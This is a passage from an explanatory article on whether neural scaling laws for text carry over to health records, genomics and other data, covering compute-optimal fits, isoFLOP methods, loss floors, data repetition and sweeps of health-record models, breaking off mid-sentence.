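# Do neural scaling laws hold for health records, genomics and other non-text data?

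## What a scaling law is and how one is measured

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known examples come from text, where error falls so regularly over such a wide range of scales that a set of small training runs can forecast the result of a much larger one. Other groups have since trained the same kinds of network on hospital records, protein sequences, DNA, gene-activity measurements from single cells, time series and tables, and asked whether the same curves appear. The definitions, formula and experimental procedure needed to understand their results all come from the work on text.

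### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A token is the unit a model reads and predicts. In text, it is a word or a piece of a word. It may be a diagnosis code in a hospital record, an amino acid in a protein, or a single letter in DNA. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the model's size is the number of parameters it has. Training adjusts them so that the model assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next.

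Training loss measures how far a model is from predicting its training data perfectly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The training loss is the average over all tokens. A token's loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of 50%, 4.6 nats at 1%, and zero at 100%. Validation loss is the same quantity on data held out of training.

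Small differences in loss matter more than they appear to, because loss is an average over every token. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), if the loss per word falls by ΔL, the probability that the model assigns to a text of n words rises by a factor of e^(nΔL). A drop of 0.01 therefore makes a 1,000-word text about 22,000 times more probable.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, spent on training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple estimate for the transformer, the standard network design for language models. Running one token through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice that again. The total is six operations per parameter per token, so for N parameters and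 D training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

This little equation matters more than it seems to, since it means that at a fixed budget every extra parameter costs training tokens.

### The formula

The basic scaling law is

L(C) = A × C^(−a) + L₀

L(C) is the loss that a model reaches after C operations of training. L₀ is the floor, the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become. The floor exists because earlier tokens do not fully determine the next one. For example, nobody could always guess the next word of a novel. The exponent a sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. The constant A sets the height of the curve and depends on the units and the training method. The formula has the same form if C is replaced with model size or the number of training tokens, but the constants are different.

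Kaplan and colleagues measured a compute exponent of a = 0.05 on text. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving that part takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. Larger exponents greatly reduce the compute needed. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured several on images and video in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, and the last two columns below are calculated from those exponents.

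| Data | Exponent a | Cut from 10× compute | Compute needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000× |
| Images, 32×32 pixels (Henighan and colleagues) | 0.10 | 21% | about 1,000× |
| Video (Henighan and colleagues) | 0.14 | 28% | about 140× |
| Images, 8×8 pixels (Henighan and colleagues) | 0.19 | 35% | about 40× |

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the text curve in the first row without a floor, so their 11% applies to the whole loss, whereas the image and video figures apply only to the part above a fitted floor. The two kinds of exponent are therefore different quantities, and the difference between them is large.

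Researchers plot scaling results on logarithmic axes because a pure power law is a straight line on them. If the loss has a floor, L₀, the curve flattens as the loss approaches it. Subtracting L₀ from the loss makes the line straight again, but a wrong estimate of L₀ also gives the wrong slope.

### The first fits

Power laws in machine learning predate large language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) split datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition into subsets that roughly doubled in size. For each subset, they searched for the model that did best on held-out data. Error fell as a power of dataset size in all four fields, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, well below the 0.5 or 1 that theory had suggested. Better model designs lowered the whole curve without changing its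 slope. With very little data, models did hardly better than guessing, and the team expected every curve to level off with enough data. A power-law fit is meaningful only between these two regions, a range that is easy to reach with web text and much harder to reach with patient data.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, then trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not the bottleneck. They recommended that someone with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only about 1.8 times as many tokens.

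Henighan and colleagues applied the method to images, video, images paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. A power law plus a floor fitted the data for each single medium. The floors and exponents varied with the data, but the best model size always grew with compute at an exponent of about 0.7, close to the 0.73 found for text. Later work on text contradicted the universal rule for dividing compute that these similar exponents suggested.

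### The isoFLOP method

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used over 400 training runs to revisit how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Their most widely copied technique uses isoFLOP curves, which plot loss against model size at fixed compute.

1. Fix a compute budget C.
2. Pick a range of model sizes. Each size N gets D = C / (6N) training tokens, so a model twice as large trains on half as many.
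3. Train every model and plot its final loss against the logarithm of its size. The points form a valley. Models on the left are too small to use their data well, and models on the right have seen too few tokens.
4. Fit a parabola through the points and take its lowest point as the compute-optimal size for that budget.
5. Repeat at other budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.
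6. Plot the best sizes against the budgets on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Its slope is the exponent for model size. Do the same for the best token counts.

The exponents were 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for training tokens, so both should grow a little over threefold for every tenfold increase in compute.

The two exponents have to add up to about 1, which follows from the compute equation alone. If the best model size N grows as C^s, the best token count, C / (6N), grows as C^(1−s). Hoffmann's exponents sum to 1, and so do Kaplan's, 0.73 and 0.27. If a study's exponents sum to something well away from 1, either the compute per token in that model does not grow in proportion to the parameter count, or something went wrong in the fit.

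Where the split itself comes from is clearer in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to all their runs at once:

L(N, D) = L₀ + P/N^α + Q/D^β

P/N^α is the penalty for a model of finite size, and Q/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. At the best split, moving a little compute from data to size lowers the first penalty as much as it raises the second. The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), and the best number of tokens as compute to the power α/(α + β). If the size penalty shrinks more slowly with scale than the token penalty, size should grow faster than tokens, and vice versa.

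The same formula explains why published exponents for text differ. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the loss above the floor falls with compute at an exponent of αβ/(α + β). Hoffmann's published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, make that about 0.15, three times Kaplan's 0.05. Yet the two fits predict similar improvements. From a loss of 2.4, with Hoffmann's fitted floor of 1.69, ten times the compute removes 30% of the 0.71 above the floor. That lowers the whole loss by about 9%, against 11% on Kaplan's fit, which has no floor. Most of the gap between 0.05 and 0.15 comes from whether the fit includes a floor, so an exponent from a paper on proteins or time series is hard to interpret without knowing how the floor was handled.

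### One budget worked through

Hoffmann's results give a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Suppose 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP are available for training. With D = 20N, the compute equation becomes C = 120N². N is then the square root of 10¹⁸, or 1 billion parameters, and D is 20 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues project almost the same number of tokens, 20.2 billion, for a model of that size.

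If the compute budget grows 100-fold, the best model under equal exponents has 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, still 20 tokens per parameter. Under Kaplan's exponents, from the same starting point, it has about 29 billion parameters and only 69 billion tokens, or 2.4 tokens per parameter. The best ratio stays fixed only when the two exponents are equal. Otherwise it changes with the budget, so a ratio reported without a budget is incomplete.

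Hoffmann and colleagues tested their version by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and beat Gopher on most other tasks.

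Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and that of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes at each training step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, but the earlier study used one schedule length for every model. Loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than a shorter run would have reached with its own schedule, so training on less data looked worse than it was. Many of the earlier models also had under 100 million parameters. The choice of schedule moved the headline exponent from 0.73 to 0.49, and anyone fitting scaling laws to a new kind of data runs the same risk, with less experience of which training recipe suits it.

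### How far to trust a fit

The rule of 20 has held up well on text. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs it listed. They refitted the law under three interpretations of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. In their tests, errors that affected small models more than large ones distorted the results more, because such errors change how the best ratio varies with compute.

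The isoFLOP method is also biased, because it fits a parabola to a curve that leans to one side whenever α and β differ. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that the fitted minimum then misses the true one even on noise-free simulated data. The error grows with the gap between α and β and with the range of sizes tested. They also redid the published isoFLOP fit for Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta. Compared with a direct fit of the three-term formula, the parabolas overestimated the best token count by about 60%, which would waste the equivalent of 6.5% of the training budget. Most of the error went away once they dropped badly centred curves and curves too flat to show a clear minimum.

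That waste is modest, and U-shaped curves with a clear minimum are good enough for most purposes. The concern is greater outside text, because Czech and colleagues report that lopsided exponents are more common in multimodal models, which combine text with images or sound. In two simulated cases of this kind, the waste rose to 8% and 10%.

A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for a given training budget, ignoring the cost of running the model afterwards. Czech and colleagues note that developers of small and medium models often deliberately train on far more data than the compute-optimal amount, since a smaller model is cheaper to run.

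Developers still use scaling laws to plan large text training runs in 2026, and loss is still falling. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's base models on one fixed held-out dataset. From those figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss has dropped about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This trend is measured over calendar time, so it combines the effects of larger budgets and better methods and is not itself a scaling law. The classical laws also assume an unlimited supply of fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) argues that this assumption is ceasing to hold and that developers must increasingly use compute on repeated or rewritten data.

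### Why losses from different data do not compare

Comparing the loss of a DNA model with that of a language model doesn't show which is better, because loss is an average per token and some tokens are harder to guess than others. A model that gives every possible token equal probability has a loss of 10.8 nats with the 50,257 tokens used by Kaplan's models, 3.0 with the twenty amino acids, and 1.39 with the four DNA letters. A loss of 1.3 would therefore be excellent on Kaplan's text but only slightly better than blind guessing on DNA.

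Even the same data give different losses in different encodings. Henighan and colleagues encoded web images at several resolutions, with three tokens per pixel, and fitted a loss floor for each. The floor was 3.13 nats per token at 8×8 pixels and 2.21 at 32×32. Per image, however, it rose from about 600 nats to about 6,800, because an 8×8 image has 192 tokens and a 32×32 image has 3,072. Neighbouring pixels in a sharper image are more alike, so each is easier to predict, but the whole image holds more information.

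A common unit makes losses easier to compare within one kind of data. Hoffmann and colleagues, for instance, compared language models with different vocabularies in bits per byte of text. Converting by a constant factor changes A and L₀ but not the exponent a, so exponents are easier to compare than loss levels. Still, the image exponents in the table above differ between resolutions, and *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) found that the text notation used for molecules affects both the loss at equal compute and the best number of tokens per parameter. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law methods, advises against mixing results across datasets or tasks at all.

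### Three questions for each kind of data

Raw losses cannot show whether scaling "works" on medical records or proteins, so the comparison has to use questions that researchers in each field can answer in their own units.

A smooth curve through five points is weak evidence that the loss follows a power law, because several formulas will fit those points. Correctly predicting the loss of a larger run is much stronger evidence. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) is a good example, using an unusual type of network inspired by nerve cells. Its fit used budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and predicted a loss of 2.74 for a run ten times larger. The actual loss was 2.76.

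Two exponents and a ratio describe the best way to split compute between model size and data. The exponents give how fast each should grow with compute, and the ratio gives the amount of data relative to model size at a stated compute budget. These are preferably estimated from isoFLOP curves whose minimum lies within the range of model sizes tested. The split assumes that more training data are available, which hospitals and biologists often cannot count on.

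A model's downstream task is the practical prediction people want it for. On text, lower loss mostly helps with that task, as Chinchilla showed, but either can improve without the other. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify photographs and found that classification kept improving with model size after the original loss had flattened out near its floor. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that among language models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores did, presumably because of better training after the pretraining stage. Some abilities may also seem to appear suddenly while the loss declines smoothly, which is a separate dispute. Users of a model of patients or proteins care most about downstream performance, which a loss curve alone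 cannot establish.

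## What sets the slope, the floor and the usable amount of data

Under Hoffmann's formula, L₀ + P/N^α + Q/D^β, other data could scale differently from text in four ways. The exponent β may be larger or smaller, which changes how much extra data helps. The floor L₀ may be higher because more of the data is random. The token count D may also be larger than the amount of useful data, either because many records are similar or because training repeats the same records many times.

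### Dimensions and the slope

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) derive the slope from the geometry of the data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but most points in that space look like static. Real photographs differ from one another in far fewer ways. The number of independent ways the examples vary is the data's intrinsic dimension, d, and the surface they lie on is the data manifold.

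Suppose that a network is large enough to fit every training example exactly. Its error on a new example then depends on the distance to the nearest example it has seen. Halving the typical gap between points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions, so the gap shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network in effect draws straight lines between its training points, and the true function is smooth and free of noise, the error grows as the square of the gap. The loss squares the error again, which gives

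loss ∝ D^(−4/d)

When the data manifold has five dimensions, the exponent is 0.8, and ten times the data removes 84% of the loss. With 40 dimensions the exponent is 0.1, and the same increase removes only 21%. A similar argument applies to model size when data are unlimited, because extra parameters let the network divide the manifold into smaller pieces. Bahri and colleagues call this the resolution-limited regime.

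The variance-limited regime described by Bahri and colleagues applies when one resource stays fixed and the other grows far beyond it. A small network with an enormous dataset has already learned nearly all it can. More data can then reduce only the error that comes from which examples the network happened to receive, and that error falls as 1/D for any kind of data. Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 on several standard image datasets, using networks with about 1,000 parameters. They found the same exponent for network width when they trained very wide networks on about 100 examples.

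Both patterns can occur in one experiment. In the linear models of *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), the bottleneck resource has an exponent that depends on the data, while resources in surplus have an exponent of 1. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the variance-limited regime little weight for language models, because their size and data both keep growing, but notes that it may matter where training data are scarce. Data are scarce for a hospital with a fixed number of patients, so enlarging its model should bring quick gains at first and then almost none.

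### Testing the geometry

The 4/d rule works well on artificial data. Bahri and colleagues trained one network on answers generated by another, varied the inputs from two to nine dimensions, and measured exponents close to 4/d. They describe the relationship as "less clear" on real image datasets. Merging the 100 categories of one dataset into broader ones did not change the exponent, but adding random noise to the images changed it considerably. They take this as a sign that networks mostly learn the structure of the inputs, whatever the labels.

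Particle physics allows a cleaner test because the dimension is known exactly. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, trained networks to reproduce the calculated strength of particle interactions, where the number of outgoing particles fixes d. For an interaction with five dimensions, 4/d is 0.8, but the measured data exponents were between 1.7 and 1.9. 4/d was a lower limit on the exponent across interactions, except those with only two outgoing particles. The team suggests that sharp spikes in the two-particle functions break the smoothness assumption.

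The lower limit on the exponent, 4/d, can be a poor guide to how much data is needed. Bahl and colleagues estimated how many examples would bring the loss down to 0.001 for one interaction with eight dimensions. Two tiny training runs, which together took under four minutes of computing, gave an exponent of 0.94 and a correct estimate of 17,000 examples. Using 4/d = 0.5 instead gave 560,000, about 30 times too many.

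Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, trained image classifiers on seven radiology datasets and four datasets of ordinary images, with 500 to 1,750 training images each. Error rose with intrinsic dimension in both groups, but much more steeply in the radiology group, so the radiology models did worse at a similar dimension and dataset size. Konz and Mazurowski attribute this at least partly to label sharpness, meaning how alike two images can be and still have different labels. For example, a small tumour changes the label of a breast scan but leaves most of the image the same. They estimated that label sharpness was about 2.5 times higher for the radiology datasets. In their formula, higher label sharpness raises the whole loss curve without changing the exponent, so two datasets with equal slopes can still need very different amounts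 of data.

Several groups have used the theory to infer a dimension from a measured exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of 0.54 for a family of chemistry models and infers a dimension of at least about 7.4. I would not rely on dimensions inferred this way.

*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also estimates the dimension d from the scaling exponent, but it sets the exponent to 2/d instead of 4/d, which by itself halves the estimate. For language, it gets about 26 dimensions from Kaplan's exponent and about 5.7 from Hoffmann's, and attributes the larger figure to Kaplan's models being undertrained.

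The manifold may not exist. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) studies modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Intrinsic dimension is undefined for that task, yet the usual estimator still returned a plausible number once the data were slightly perturbed. Diagnosis codes and DNA letters are also discrete symbols, so a dimension estimated for them is worth checking before it is used in a forecast.

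### Rival accounts of the slope

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two measurable properties of a sequence rather than from manifolds. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which they fit as n^(−c). The second is how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text, which they fit as n^(−h) above a floor.

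The argument then takes three steps:

1. A correlation estimated from D tokens carries sampling noise of about D^(−1/2). A model can use tokens at distance n only if their correlation stands out from that noise.
2. The usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2c)).
3. Putting that distance into the uncertainty curve gives a loss above the floor that falls as D^(−h/(2c)).

For a collection of short stories, h = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which gives a predicted data exponent of 0.185. The prediction for Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Models trained from scratch on each collection had learning curves consistent with these values. The tests were small, with usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, and the team had to estimate h from trained networks. Still, any sequence has the two properties that h and c describe, so if this account is right, medical histories and genomes should each have their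 own exponent.

Liu and Gore (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They hold that the exponents are fixed at 1/3 for data, 1/3 for model size and 1/6 for compute, and that the data change only the constants in front. They attribute the 1/3 for data to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, because learning slows in a predictable way as predictions become confident. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains part of the exponent for model size. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and the resulting error shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width. Error also falls in inverse proportion to depth, and together these give 1/3 for the parameter count.

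Hoffmann's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 are close to 1/3, and Liu and Gore obtained good fits to three families of language models. Those models all learned from text, so the fits cannot show whether the exponents hold for other data. The softmax argument also requires the next token to be fairly predictable, which may not be true of some biological sequences. Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts could be right, with exponents that depend on the data early in training and an exponent of 1/3 later.

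Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) report results in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that fit neither account neatly. They trained small transformers to predict the next step of a random walk on a randomly connected network of points. Nothing in those data follows a power law, but the loss did, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. When they trained on progressively simplified versions of English, the model-size exponent shifted steadily with the randomness of the data, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. If exponents were universal, simplifying the text should not have changed either one.

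### Randomness and the floor

The random walk also illustrates a floor. One network in that experiment had 8,192 points and 53,292 links, or about 13 neighbours per point, and the walker chose among them at random, so even a model that had learned every link would have a loss of about 2.6 nats per step. The particle-physics models, by contrast, learned from calculated values with almost no noise, and their fitted floors were close to zero.

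The floor limits how much scaling can reduce the loss. For example, a model might have a loss of 1.30 on two datasets with different floors. If the floor is 1.25, halving the part above it lowers the loss to 1.275, a 2% improvement. If the floor is 0.50, the same halving lowers the loss to 0.90, a 31% improvement.

A floor also makes the slope look shallower than it is. On logarithmic axes, the apparent slope is the true exponent multiplied by (L − L₀)/L, the share of the loss above the floor. When the floor makes up half of the loss, the curve looks half as steep as it should. This effect explains most of the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's compute exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Noisy data will therefore seem to scale badly even when the true exponent is ordinary.

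Loss can plateau because there is too little training data as well as because the data are noisy. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained ever larger models on just 200 million tokens of web text, and the loss levelled off towards 3.43. When they also varied the amount of text, their fits gave a floor of 1.89 to 1.96 for unlimited data. About 1.5 of the 3.43 therefore came from a shortage of data rather than randomness in the text. A curve that flattens on a small hospital dataset has the same two possible causes, and only training on different numbers of patients can separate them.

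The floor also depends on the model's input. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, uncertainty about the next token keeps falling as the context grows, so a model with a shorter context has a higher floor. A diagnosis that looks random given a list of earlier codes may be predictable from a blood test that the list omits. Measurement noise, a particular problem for single-cell data, also raises the floor, and a larger model cannot remove this effect.

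### Related records

Bahri's theorems assume that training examples are drawn independently, but biological and medical records rarely are. Proteins come in families that each descend from a common ancestor, and one patient may account for dozens of hospital visits.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this problem. If n records fall into groups of m, and r is the correlation between records in the same group, the effective sample size is

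n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For estimating an average, a million protein sequences in families of 100, with a within-family correlation r of 0.5, are worth about 20,000 independent ones (1,000,000 / 50.5). Making each family ten times larger would add nine million sequences but raise the effective number by less than 1%, because no family can be worth more than 1/r = 2 independent sequences. Doubling the number of families would double the effective number.

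The formula is only an analogy for neural networks. It concerns one average, whereas a network learns many things at once, and the differences between relatives may be what it needs to learn. At a correlation of 0.5, the difference between two members of a family has half the variance of the difference between two unrelated sequences, so relatives make it easier to isolate the effect of a small change. Repeat visits likewise show how an illness develops, which no number of single visits by different patients could. The analogy does give a reason to distrust raw counts, because two databases with the same number of tokens can hold very different amounts of information. The one with more families or more patients is usually the better choice.

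### Repeated passes over the same data

When fresh data run out, developers can train on the same data again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what that is worth by training about 400 language models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes over the data. They assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, which leads to a formula for effective data:

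D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant, 15.4. D′ replaces D in Hoffmann's formula. The values below are calculated from R*.

| Passes over the data | Worth, in multiples of the unique data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 15.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Repeating training data a few times is nearly as good as using new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than a model that made a single pass over 178 billion. Each further repeat helps less, and the total benefit approaches a fixed limit.

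Muennighoff and colleagues treated parameters beyond the compute-optimal size for the unique data in the same way, with a constant of 5.3. These parameters lose their value sooner than repeated tokens do, so the formula favours spending extra compute on more passes over the data before larger models. In one check on 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than Hoffmann's rule suggested reached a lower loss. *DIVER-1* (2025) has since applied the formula to recordings from electrodes inside the skull, where unique data are scarce.

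In the formula, extra passes over the data can become useless but never harmful. This is a large gap, because real models can overfit, meaning they memorise their training data and get worse on other data. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and left most of the affected runs out of the fit.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with limited data and unlimited compute. With the usual training recipe and 200 million tokens, a 300-million-parameter model overfitted after too many passes over the data, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. Much of the trouble came from too little weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The customary value is 0.1, but the best value for their largest models was 3.2. Once they tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes together, loss fell steadily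 with model size, even for models with 140 times as many parameters per token as Hoffmann's rule recommends.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, called ensembling, lowered the loss further. The estimated best loss on the 200 million tokens was 3.75 with the usual recipe, 3.43 with strong weight decay, and 3.17 with large ensembles as well. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure relies on extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but an ensemble of five trained models did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Users don't have to run the whole ensemble, because a single model of 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the gain.

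These results suggest that the ceiling of 16.4 depends on the training recipe as much as on the data. The slope hardly changed, with data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 for all three recipes. Better training therefore got more out of each token but did not increase the relative benefit of adding tokens. The experiments covered 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens of web text, and the constant of 15.4 and the best weight decay may not carry over to patient records or to protein databases, where models also overfit. Anyone working with those data would have to tune the recipe again before concluding that they had reached the limit of the data.

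## Health records: dividing compute between model size and patient data

An electronic health record resembles text because it lists diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and visits as dated codes. Researchers can put these codes in order and train a language-model architecture to predict the next one. Four studies have run isoFLOP sweeps on such sequences and found the same valley-shaped curves as on text, but the best number of training tokens per parameter ranged from about 4 to about 1,000.

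### Turning a chart into tokens

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, describe a typical scheme. Most of the team work at Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, and their data come from Epic Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from 310 health systems. Each history starts with tokens for sex, race, age and starting year. Medical events follow in order of time. A visit by an invented heart patient would look like this:

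| Event | Tokens |
|---|---|
| A cardiology visit begins | "office visit start", "cardiology" |
| Diagnosis of coronary artery disease, code I25.10 | I25, 10 |
| Cholesterol test result | "total cholesterol", "9th decile" |
| Order for low-dose aspirin, code B01AC06 | B01, AC, 06 |
| The visit ends | "office visit end" |
| Four months pass | "3–6 months" |

Splitting the codes keeps the vocabulary small, at 7,105 tokens, and lets related drugs share tokens. For example, all drugs whose codes start with B01 act against blood clots. For laboratory results, the team sorted each test's values into ten bins with equal numbers of results, so a result in the 9th decile is higher than 80% of the others. Thirteen time tokens cover gaps from a few minutes to six months, and the team repeated the six-month token for longer gaps.

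During training, the model predicts each token from all the earlier ones. After "total cholesterol", for example, it assigns a probability to each of the ten bins. A model with no information about the patient would give each bin 10%, for a loss of 2.3 nats. The model can do better if the patient's earlier results were high. The trained model can generate a possible future for a patient by sampling one token at a time. The share of 20 such futures that include, say, a return to hospital estimates the probability of that event, without any labelled examples of the task.

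Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, represented each medical code as a single token, which takes a vocabulary of 225,568. Taiwan and the US code the same drug differently, so they mapped 85,245 Taiwanese drug billing codes onto 3,566 international ones before combining the two countries' records. In another experiment they replaced each code with its written name. The loss soon fell almost to zero, because the rest of a name is easy to predict from its first word or two. The model had memorised the names of diseases and drugs, but it was worse at predicting disease than the model trained on codes.

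### Four sweeps

*Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the first of the four sweeps, which used MIMIC-IV, a public database of emergency and intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. Sun and colleagues then ran one on insurance claims from about 3 million people in Taiwan and records from about 2 million in the United States. Waxler and colleagues used Cosmos for their sweep of Comet, a family of models that Epic later renamed Curiosity. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Cosmos sweep for the next version. The table shows how much data was available for training. The patient count for Comet, the token count for Sun's data and Sun's tokens per parameter are calculated from published figures.

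| Study | Patients | Tokens | Model sizes | Exponent for size | Exponent for tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 217,000 | 267 million | 1 million to 982 million | 0.58 | 0.44 | about 1,000 |
| Sun and colleagues | 4.6 million | about 7.6 billion | 70 million to 2.8 billion | 0.34 | 0.69 | 4 to 25 |
| Waxler and colleagues | 106 million | 136 billion | 2 million to 1 billion | 0.520 | 0.512 | about 1,000 |
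| Nagarathnam and colleagues | 172 million | 289 billion | up to 4.3 billion | 0.52 | 0.50 | about 75 |

Each pair of exponents adds up to slightly more than 1 because compute per token grows a little more slowly than model size. The usual compute equation, C ≈ 6ND, leaves out some of the operations in attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. These operations make up a larger share of the total in small models. Waxler and colleagues count twice as many operations as the equation gives for the smallest Comet model, with 62 million parameters, and about 1.4 times as many for the largest, with 1 billion.

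### Why the MIMIC exponents are uncertain

Zhang and colleagues warn that so few tokens may make their exponents imprecise. Their budgets also covered only a 16-fold range, compared with 500-fold in Hoffmann's work on text. Over that range, an exponent of 0.58 makes the best model 5.0 times larger, and Hoffmann's 0.49 makes it 3.9 times larger. A 28% error in the best size at one end of the range would account for the whole difference between the two exponents. Such errors are easy to make when loss barely changes with model size near the minimum. Zhang and colleagues also fitted each curve of loss against model size to only the six models with the lowest loss, and used the same standard training settings for every size.

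The dataset was also too small. Their fit puts the best token count for a model of 28 million parameters above 10 billion, at least 37 times what MIMIC-IV provides for training. Even at 9 million parameters, the same fit gives more than 4 billion tokens, or about 16 passes over the data. With that much repetition, the positions of the valleys partly reflect a shortage of patients.

### The Taiwanese and US sweep

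Sun and colleagues' exponents differ much more from those for text. Their fit implies that ten times the compute should go to a model 2.2 times larger, trained on 4.9 times as many tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters rises with the budget, from about 4 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 25 at 2 × 10²⁰. The U-shaped curves resemble those of language models but the exponents do not, although Sun and colleagues describe their scaling laws as similar.

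The study's listed model sizes also look too small. A model stores a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. With 225,568 tokens and 768 numbers per row, that table alone has 173 million parameters, yet the whole model is listed at 160 million. The listed compute, 1.6 billion operations per token, is roughly what a model with 265 million parameters would need. The listed sizes therefore seem to leave out much of the vocabulary table, which makes up a larger share of small models than of large ones. Correcting them would probably lower the size exponent further below 0.34, so this error doesn't explain why the study is an outlier. Possible reasons include the single-token scheme, the insurance data and the training settings.

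### From 1,000 tokens per parameter to 75

Comparing the two Cosmos studies is more informative, because the same company ran the same method on two versions of the same database. Waxler and colleagues trained ten model sizes at four compute budgets and found that model size and data should grow at almost equal rates as compute increases, with about 1,000 tokens per parameter. Nagarathnam and colleagues ran a new sweep at four budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The growth rates hardly changed, but the ratio fell about 13-fold, to between 70 and 80 tokens per parameter.

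The exponents and the ratio can move separately. On logarithmic axes, the exponents are the slopes of the lines for the best model size and best token count, and the ratio depends on how far apart the lines are. Hoffmann's formula has a size penalty, P/N^α, and a data penalty, Q/D^β. If both penalties shrink at the same rate, so that β = α, the best ratio is

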